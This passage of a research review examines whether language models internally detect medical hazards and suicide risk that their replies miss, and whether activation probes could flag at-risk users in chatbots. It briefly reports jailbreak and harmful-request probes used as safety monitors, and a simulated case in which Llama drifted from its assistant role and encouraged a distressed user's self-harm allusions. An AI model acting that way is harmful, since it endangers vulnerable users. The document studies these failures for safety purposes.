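Concept steering lost more hazards that the model had previously caught than it corrected missed ones. Changing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than concept steering did (26), but lost 29. The separator vector did best, though it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At strength 1, it corrected five hazards and lost five, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. A few answers could have changed even without steering, because Qwen's baseline answers were randomly sampled, whereas the steered answers always used the most probable next token. At strength 5, the separator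 vector gained 10 hazards overall and the random direction lost 6, which suggests that the vector has some specific effect. The comparison doesn't count new false alarms on the benign cases, so part of the gain could come from the model giving warnings more often.

The SAE result is weak evidence about SAE steering in general. Basu and colleagues trained the SAE on 62,662 token activations from the same 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. The SAE was barely sparse, with an average of 1,455 features (9%) active on each token, compared with fewer than 300 in the much larger SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained. Basu and colleagues also found that 3,695 features, almost a quarter of the total, were associated with hazards, which suggests that the SAE hadn't isolated a hazard concept.

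Intervening on the hazard features changed no results, and neither did intervening on random ones. This is also odd because the method replaced Qwen's activations with the SAE's imperfect copies, which would normally change some answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the intervention may have been too weak or may not have worked as intended.

### How large is the gap?

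The 53-point figure comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which are different quantities. AUROC measures how well scores rank hazards above benign cases across all thresholds. A detection rate is the share of hazards that one particular rule catches. It doesn't count false alarms, so a rule that flags every case has a detection rate of 100% but an AUROC of 0.5.

For a yes-or-no answer, AUROC is the average of the share of hazards it catches and the share of benign cases it correctly passes, if ties count as half. Qwen's answers correctly passed 84.4% of the benign cases, so their AUROC is

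(0.451 + 0.844) / 2 ≈ 0.65

The probe then scores 0.98 and the model's answers 0.65. The probe was correct in about 96% of cases and the answers in about 70%, while calling every case benign would be correct in 64%.

The search for key phrases also missed many good answers. Qwen often phrased its advice in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is natural because the prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message. A refined search raised the detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%. The original phrases were also a poor fit for some of the 144 hazards. Privacy accounted for 21 of them and following a prescription for 16, and a sensible answer to these might not mention an emergency department or an urgent call to a doctor.

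The probe's score may be inflated, because hazards and benign cases mostly came from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patients or about them. A rule that used only the source, labelling physician-written cases as hazards and the rest as benign, would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of about 0.83. Differences in style, length and layout could reveal the source.

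The source of the cases can't explain the whole result, though. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranks about 660 of them in the wrong order. In 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs, a physician wrote both cases, so their source can't distinguish them. Even if all 660 errors were among these pairs, the probe's AUROC on the physician-written cases would be about 0.93, while that of Qwen's original answers was only 0.57. By the same calculation, the probe's AUROC among the real messages, which include 12 hazards, is only certain to be at least about 0.71. These figures are rough because they treat the cross-validated AUROC as a single ranking.

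It is harder to rule out that the probe relies on vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, and later layers added only about 0.02. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a case, and at such an early layer that average probably reflects mostly which words the case contains. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier would show how much of its performance depends on more than the presence of medical terms.

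The probe was also trained on physicians' labels, while Qwen was given only a short instruction. From the labels, the probe could learn, for example, that the physicians counted certain privacy problems as hazards, which the instruction didn't specify. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the instruction left the task unclear. Giving Qwen a few labelled examples in the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

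Basu and colleagues also claim that the model "knows that it knows". Their separator vector distinguished the hazards Qwen caught from those it missed, with an AUROC of 0.81. A simpler explanation is that the vector distinguishes types of hazard. Steerling-8B caught seven of nine paediatric emergencies but none of the ten cases about reconciling medications. If Qwen's results also varied by type, a vector that detected emergencies would predict which hazards Qwen caught.

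The failure of steering isn't strong evidence for the gap either, since the probe's direction may be only part of what controls the answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* considers the same objection to its finding that models act against their internal beliefs in games. It replies that if an accurate estimate is readily accessible in a model's activations and the model's actions don't fully use it, the model is still failing to act on information it has. This is reasonable, but it depends on the probe measuring the right thing. A probe that partly detects vocabulary or source would overstate how much information the model could have acted on.

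The study offers almost no direct evidence on suicide and overdose, because only two of its hazards concerned suicide risk and only four concerned overdoses in children. Steerling-8B caught both suicide cases and missed all four overdoses.

### A verdict lost at the last step

A model's output can contain information that its answer doesn't show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument it hadn't seen in training.

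This looks like a very large knowledge-action gap, but most of the information had reached the model's output. Villuri and colleagues calculated the margin

m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

When the model must choose one of the two words, it answers "yes" if the margin m is above zero. Suppose valid conclusions have margins of about 4 and invalid ones about 2. The model says "yes" to both, although a threshold of 3 would separate them. In the experiment, the margin had an AUROC of 0.89, but every value was above zero. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins towards zero.

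Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the margin to diagnose the failure. If both score well, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe scores well, the model has computed something that its output doesn't express. If both score poorly, there is little for a probe to recover. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.989 and the margin's was 0.980, so very little was hidden from the output. On a task of following long routes on a grid, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored only 0.58 with the probe and 0.54 with the margin, so the method doesn't find hidden knowledge in every case.

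Qwen3-8B gave 113 free-form answers that contained neither "yes" nor "no", and counting them as wrong reduced its accuracy to 85%. Using the margin instead, with a fitted threshold, gave 94%. As with the missed phrases in the triage study, the scoring method can miss a judgement that the model made.

These experiments used artificial logic and grid problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show what happened in the triage study. But they suggest a simple test, in which researchers ask Qwen 2.5 7B for a yes-or-no judgement on each case and record the margin between the two answers. If the margin's AUROC were close to the probe's, a badly placed threshold would explain most of the missed hazards. If it were close to 0.5, there would be a better case that the answer leaves out something the model has computed.

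### Telling the model that the writer is at risk

If models responded badly only because they failed to recognise risk, telling them about the risk should improve their replies. Goel and colleagues tested this on eight chat models with three collections of suicidal and self-harm posts. Each model answered every post under four conditions: with no added information, with a label describing the post's content, with a response protocol developed with clinicians, and with both the label and the protocol. They used GPT-5-nano to check whether each reply refused to engage and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information or agreeing uncritically. They counted a reply as risky if it had at least one fault.

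The labels made models more willing to engage, but they often made the replies worse. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of risky replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 55.5% to 71.8%, while refusals of any kind fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. In Gemma-3-27B, labels on the posts from X reduced the share of replies that overlooked something important from 11.9% to 6.2%, but raised the share with inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. The problems included irrelevant crisis resources and unnecessary escalation.

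The protocol alone significantly reduced risk in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. It gave instructions for acknowledging distress, checking immediate safety and directing people to support, with different versions for three levels of concern. With both the protocol and the labels, risk fell in all 24 combinations, to between 1.9% and 6.6%. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been choosing how to respond to a disclosure, rather than recognizing it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a hint about the person's concerns lowered the share of suitable replies in most models.

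The Reddit labels came from a classifier that detects themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden, so some could have been wrong or unhelpful. The same team developed the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so a reply that follows the protocol may do well against the list without helping a real person more. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether people in crisis would find the replies supportive.

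The refusal direction, which the team built without any suicide data, predicted which disclosures a model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset. The mechanism that makes models refuse harmful requests may therefore also make them refuse some people who ask for support. Suppressing refusal did not reliably make the answers safer.

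This direction measures refusal rather than risk, because the AUROCs compare disclosures that a model refused with disclosures that it answered, and include no harmless messages. A disclosure with a low reading may be more likely to get an answer but just as serious as one with a high reading. The result is evidence about how models decide whether to engage, but it doesn't show whether they can distinguish a disclosure from a passage from a novel.

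In an exploratory analysis, Goel and colleagues traced which internal features contributed to 20 inattentive replies from three small models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, features for suicide risk activated features for crisis resources, but a separate pattern for writing a supportive letter shaped the reply. This shows how a model could register the topic and still give a generic answer. The evidence is weak because a language model named the features and the analysis covered only inattentive replies.

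### Recognition judged from the reply

Research on chatbots' behaviour often uses "recognised" in a different sense. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set several criteria for a good reply to each conversation. Three language models judged whether the final reply met them. The study counted a crisis as "recognised" if the reply met every criterion for identifying it, and did not examine the models' activations.

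By this definition, the models recognised the crisis in 36,337 of about 53,500 replies, or 68%. Of those replies, 35.3% left out at least one action clinicians had specified for connecting the person with help. The best model left out such an action in 15.9% of the conversations where it recognised the crisis, and the worst in 69.6%.

Most of the replies were better than these figures suggest. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing action and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. A strict rule also raises the failure rate. If replies had to meet two criteria and met each one independently 80% of the time, 36% would miss at least one. It would help to know how often replies missed an action when they showed no recognition of the crisis, since a similar rate would mean that recognition makes little difference.

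It was hard to judge whether a reply recognised a crisis. Clinicians agreed with one another 75.1% of the time on the criteria for identifying a crisis, the lowest rate of the seven categories. They differed over whether a reply must name the person's distress or can show recognition indirectly, so a tactful reply could count as a failure to recognise the crisis.

Llama 4 Maverick's replies may reveal little about whether it recognizes a crisis. They met only 20.2% of the identification criteria, and Rein and colleagues infer that the model often doesn't register the crisis. But it was also one of the three judges that decided whether replies met the criteria, and clinicians' labels supported the choice of that panel. Applying a written criterion is easier than spotting a crisis unprompted, so its role as a judge doesn't show that it registers every disclosure. Still, its poor replies could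 also come from a tendency not to mention what it has detected.

Another test suggests that models can often identify good behaviour that they don't produce. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model's own reply had failed. The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when the prompt stated it, but they usually didn't prefer that reply when the prompt left the criterion out. This pattern accounted for 85% of the lost score, weighted by the importance of each criterion, while an inability to tell the replies apart accounted for 4.1%. The models sometimes argued that it was right to leave out the action the criterion called for. The test measured judgements of finished replies, so it doesn't explain why a model left out the action when it wrote its own.

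The triage study and DistressBench can classify the same reply in opposite ways, for example when the reply is to "I have written the letters and I don't want to be here any more".

| Reply | Triage study | DistressBench |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. It sounds as though you're thinking about ending your life." | Hazard missed, because the reply recommends no action | Crisis probably recognised, but help missing |
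| "Call 988." | Hazard caught | Crisis possibly not recognised, because the reply doesn't acknowledge the person's distress |

Basu and colleagues compare activations with recommended actions, while Rein and colleagues compare acknowledgement in the reply with actions in the same reply. The two gaps cover different stages, so adding or subtracting their percentages would be meaningless. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also judge recognition from replies, by whether the reply explicitly recognises the writer's suicide risk.

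Researchers could connect the two meanings by running an open model on the DistressBench conversations and on matched conversations without a crisis, and recording its activations. If a risk probe gave a high reading but the reply didn't acknowledge the crisis, that would point to a failure between the activations and the answer. A low reading would suggest that the model hadn't separated the message from ordinary conversation, or that the probe was measuring the wrong thing. The message "I've found the dog a new home and sorted the paperwork; they'll all be fine" would be a particularly good test, because the model might congratulate the writer on being organised whether or not it had registered the risk.

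## Using internal readings to flag conversations

A company can use an internal reading as an alarm while a person is talking to a chatbot. Google already does this in Gemini, its family of language models, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Most published tests of such alarms cover cyberattacks, harassment or harmful requests in general, so they are only an indirect guide to how well an alarm would find people at risk of suicide. Explicit signs of suicide risk are also rare among chatbot users, so even a fairly accurate alarm would mostly flag people who are not at risk.

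### From activations to an alarm

A chatbot computes activations when it processes a message, before it answers, so the detector can reuse them. The detector uses a direction, a probe or an SAE feature to score each token, then pools the token scores into one score for the conversation. If that score is above a threshold, the software acts, for example by showing a crisis line, switching to a more careful model, or passing the conversation to a second model or a person for checking.

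Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use two thresholds. The detector passes conversations that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model reads the conversations in between and decides whether to flag them. If the thresholds were 1 and 4, the detector would pass a recipe request that scored 0.2 and immediately flag a disclosure of self-harm that scored 4.5. "The novel ends with its narrator's suicide" might score 2.8, and the language model could then pass it because nobody is in danger.

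The usual alternative is a separate classifier that reads only the text. Ash, the mental health chatbot, uses one with two stages. As Stamatis and colleagues describe it, a fast model flags messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks them.

The main argument for probes is their low cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the chatbot. They say their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers. The saving is smaller compared with a design like Ash's, where the expensive model checks only the messages a fast one flags.

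Probes also add almost no delay. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the total delay with separate filters before and after the chatbot as

T(input filter) + T(chatbot) + T(output filter) + 2 × T(network)

A probe runs alongside the chatbot, so the total time is whichever of the two takes longer. The probe that Khatri and colleagues built took less than a millisecond, while generating an answer typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. A text classifier can also avoid delaying the answer. Ash's classifier, for example, runs in parallel with the chat model and triggers a crisis banner on its own.

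Neither probes nor separate text classifiers are always more accurate. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) report what they call anecdotal evidence that a much smaller text model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly outperformed their best methods for reading GPT-4o's activations. A probe may have an advantage when it can use what the chat model has inferred from context. When an Ash user wrote about self-harm in a private code, the chat model interpreted it correctly, but the separate classifier didn't flag it.

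A text classifier is easier to maintain than a probe because it keeps working when the company replaces the chatbot. A probe's direction has meaning only in the model it came from, so after a major update engineers have to run the labelled texts through the new model, retrain the probe and reset its threshold. A minor update may need less work, since Du and colleagues found that truth probes from a base model worked almost as well on its chat version. A company that builds its app on another firm's model usually can't use a probe, because it receives only the model's text.

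Training a probe also requires examples of real disclosures, which are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from only 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than the same number as positive ones, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped as much as doubling the number of real ones. When the model wrote 10 or 20 times as many, performance fell, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Spam is a much simpler concept than suicide risk, so detecting disclosures may require more examples.

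### Long inputs in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data included harmful requests placed before, after or inside very large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. How a probe pooled its token scores strongly affected its results.

| Pooling method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
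|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

At this much larger scale, averages again lost brief signals and maximum scores again picked up stray peaks. The team selected the ten-token window for further tests. Training a weighted-average probe directly on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

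The selected probe had an overall error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same inputs. Using the probe for most inputs and sending the least certain 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of error are wide. This error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. A company might well choose different weights for suicide risk, where a missed disclosure could lead to a death and a false alarm might only show someone a helpline number they don't need.

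The probe did much worse on conversations in which harmful intent became clear over several messages, missing 26% of them compared with Flash's 14%. The same weakness would matter for implicit disclosures such as the sentence about the dog, whose meaning depends on earlier messages. The probe also flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, which resemble attacks as a discussion of suicide in fiction resembles a disclosure.

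A newer design might be better at detecting risk that builds gradually. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes activations from every layer and produces a new score at each token. Its small recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so it could accumulate evidence over a conversation. Like the Gemini probes, it is designed to detect cyber misuse.

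### Probes for harassment, toxicity and general harm

Tillman and Mossing compared several ways of reading GPT-4o on 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for restricted content, and reported results for harassment and violence. In prompted probing, they added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and probed the last activation before the model's answer. Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labelled examples. Another method used an SAE with about 512,000 features, took each feature's maximum over the passage, and trained a probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between passages with and without the content. With enough examples, it did about as well as prompted probing, and it beat a plain probe on the last token.

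Prompted probing loses much of the savings in compute, because the model has to process the passage again with the question. The reading also reflects what the model computes when asked about violence, and the model might not compute the same thing in an ordinary conversation. When Tillman and Mossing trained the SAE method on English passages, it carried over to other languages less well than the plain probe did.

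*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* tested ready-made SAEs for three Gemma 2 models on jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic language. It summed each feature's strength over all tokens, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on these yes-or-no values. The classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8 and beat both word counts and a probe on the last token. They had an advantage over the probe because they used features from every token.

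Khatri and colleagues trained a six-layer network on the last token's activation from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The network has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as Llama. Its F1 was 99% on direct requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. The best of the separate guard models in the comparison scored 90% on BeaverTails and 82% on AEGIS 2.0. Khatri and colleagues took the guard models' scores from other papers, so the test conditions may not match exactly.

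AEGIS 2.0 comes closest to testing self-harm detection, since self-harm is one of its 12 hazard categories. Some of its prompts are forum posts from the Suicide Watch dataset on Kaggle. But Khatri and colleagues report a single score for all the categories, so the probe could do well overall and badly on self-harm. The probe could also flag the forum posts because of their style.

### Do SAE features beat plain probes?

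Two studies from 2025 contradict the favourable results for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they chose the best of five standard kinds of probe on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes included. SAE probes won on the validation data for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average score on the test data, which can happen when a method wins validation partly by luck. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although the team had expected them to help there.

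Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether probes for harmful requests still worked on new datasets and new jailbreaks. In Gemma 2 9B, a plain linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, and a combination of about 20 that did fit it performed distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Plain probes also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE discards relevant information. After these and similar results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

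The SAE was still useful for checking the training data. Its features revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have learned instead of harmful intent. The same check could be useful for self-harm datasets that take their risk posts and controls from different forums.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE features looked better when pooled over many tokens, but the advantage shrank when the plain probe could also use a learned weighted average of the tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other. It warns against attributing the whole difference to pooling, because the studies also used different features, classifiers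 and baselines.

Later tests mostly favour plain probes. On eight text datasets, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAE features at best equalled probes on the original activations. A slower method, which solves for the active features separately for each activation instead of using an SAE's encoder, did better than both, so the encoder may cause some of the drop in performance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known features, so that one can check exactly when each feature is active. Probes trained on labels had an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

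A plain probe with carefully chosen pooling is therefore the better starting point for a self-harm alarm when labelled examples are available. An SAE feature may still be worth trying when there are no labels, or to find out what a probe has learned.

This evidence does not establish how accurately either method would detect self-harm. The main tests of the Gemini probes concern cyberattacks, the other detection studies report no separate self-harm score, and Kantamneni and colleagues mainly report averages over many unrelated tasks. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested self-harm separately, but in small models and on single social media posts. A company would need to test a probe on long conversations before relying on it.

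### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of users show signs of suicide risk in a given week, and that a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, 1,500 show signs of risk and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that this share of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for messages is 0.05%, under a broader definition that includes suicidal thoughts and implicit indicators. A detector with the same error rates that judged each message separately would have a precision of only about 4%.

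False alarms also accumulate over a user's messages. If each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, someone who sends 100 such messages in a week has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that weekly chance at 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per message.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to a medical test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially. The detector in the example would flag 1.1% of users, so counting its flags would give a prevalence estimate more than seven times the true share.

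Precision is higher where risk is more common. Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to audit Ash conversations, and clinicians read a random 600 of them. The model had flagged all six with suicidal or self-harm content and five without it, a precision of 55%. If the error rates were the same but the prevalence were 0.15%, its precision would be about 15%. Six cases are too few to establish how many disclosures the model misses, and its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

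A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct flags in the example and 5% of the false ones. About 1,283 correct flags and 499 false ones remain, so precision rises to 72%, while the share of at-risk users that the system finds falls from 90% to 85.5%. This assumes that the two stages' errors are unrelated. If both stages flag novels about suicide as disclosures, the second check will help less.

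Human reviewers' limited time also affects where the threshold can be set. In the first half of the Ash audit, a flag in just one of the language model's four runs could send a conversation to clinicians. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so in the second half the team required flags in at least three of the four runs.

The precision a system needs depends on what it does after flagging a conversation. If one in eight flagged people is at risk, showing all eight a crisis line seems reasonable, but calling the police on them would not be.

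### Readings of the model's own drift

Emotional conversations can change a chatbot's behaviour, and researchers can measure this from its activations too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded their activations. The axis is a model's mean activation as its usual assistant character minus its mean activation as the other characters. A falling projection onto this axis means the model is drifting away from its assistant role.

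The team then simulated thousands of conversations. The models stayed in their assistant role while helping with code but drifted steadily away from it in therapy-style conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, vulnerable emotional disclosures were among the user messages that best predicted drift.

The reading measures the model's drift, not the user's risk. A philosophical conversation with someone in no danger can produce a large drift, while a request for help with code from a person at risk may produce none. The reading would therefore fail as a suicide detector, but it could indicate that the model's next replies may be unsafe. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted into the role of a distressed user's romantic companion and then encouraged the user's allusions to self-harm.

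The researchers prevented this by activation capping, which keeps the projection within its normal range. For example, if the lowest normal projection is 3 and the current one is 1, capping adds 2 units along the axis. In tests on 1,100 role-play jailbreak attempts, steering towards the assistant role significantly reduced harmful responses. Capping was similarly effective, cutting them by roughly half without reducing the models' abilities. Its benefit for people at risk is less certain, because the evidence comes from simulated users and a few case studies.

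### What companies disclose

Google's probes for cyberattacks show that a company can run internal detectors in a major product, but most public descriptions of self-harm detection concern classifiers that read text, such as Ash's. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers "designed to recognize signs of crisis and surface support in real time" (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*), but did not specify whether they read text or activations.

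Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, so a request that looks harmless by itself may get a more cautious answer. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The announcement doesn't mention reading ChatGPT's activations.

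Products respond to flags differently. When Ash's classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chat model's replies more closely for up to five turns. ChatGPT can refer users to crisis lines, and OpenAI has added a feature that helps people at risk of suicide connect with someone they trust. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting it up could be difficult for a person in crisis. OpenAI has also added alerts for parents of teenagers, but a better detector wouldn't help if the alert never reached anyone, and Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, described a report in which the alerts didn't work.

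Human review also has limits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. An accurate internal score might help such a team decide what to read first.

### Law and privacy

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year, without identifying users, how many referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The law requires evidence-based methods for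 measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't require a particular technology, so an operator could use a text classifier or a probe. New York has a similar requirement for AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

Referral counts will be hard to interpret. An operator whose detector has 12% precision could report many more referrals than one with a better detector, even if both have the same number of users at risk.

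The main objection to this kind of detection is privacy, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Scoring every message for suicide risk creates sensitive health information about people who never asked for an assessment, and most of the positive results may be wrong. Users also can't see an internal reading, so they can't easily challenge it. People who fear that a disclosure will lead to a call to their parents or the police may stop disclosing, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else can respond.

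One reply is that the company's computers have to process the message anyway, and a probe adds only a number. The company can delete that number at once, and if the only response is to show a crisis line in the chat, no other person needs to know. This is a good answer to the objection to scoring itself, but it doesn't cover what companies may do with stored scores. A score can reveal something the user only hinted at, and a court might later demand it. Deleting scores quickly would reduce this risk. OpenAI says in its announcement that it keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time, but doesn't specify how long.

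Another reply is that automatic scoring can reduce the number of private conversations that employees read. The reduction depends on precision. At 12% precision, reviewers would read about seven conversations without signs of risk for every one with them. Companies also use chats for purposes other than helping the person who wrote them. For a study by the nonprofit Transluce, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and shared anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, to make simulated users more realistic.

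Consent can address part of the objection to alerts, because an adult who has named a trusted contact in advance has some control over who learns of a crisis. Alerting someone without that consent requires much stronger evidence than a single internal score can provide.
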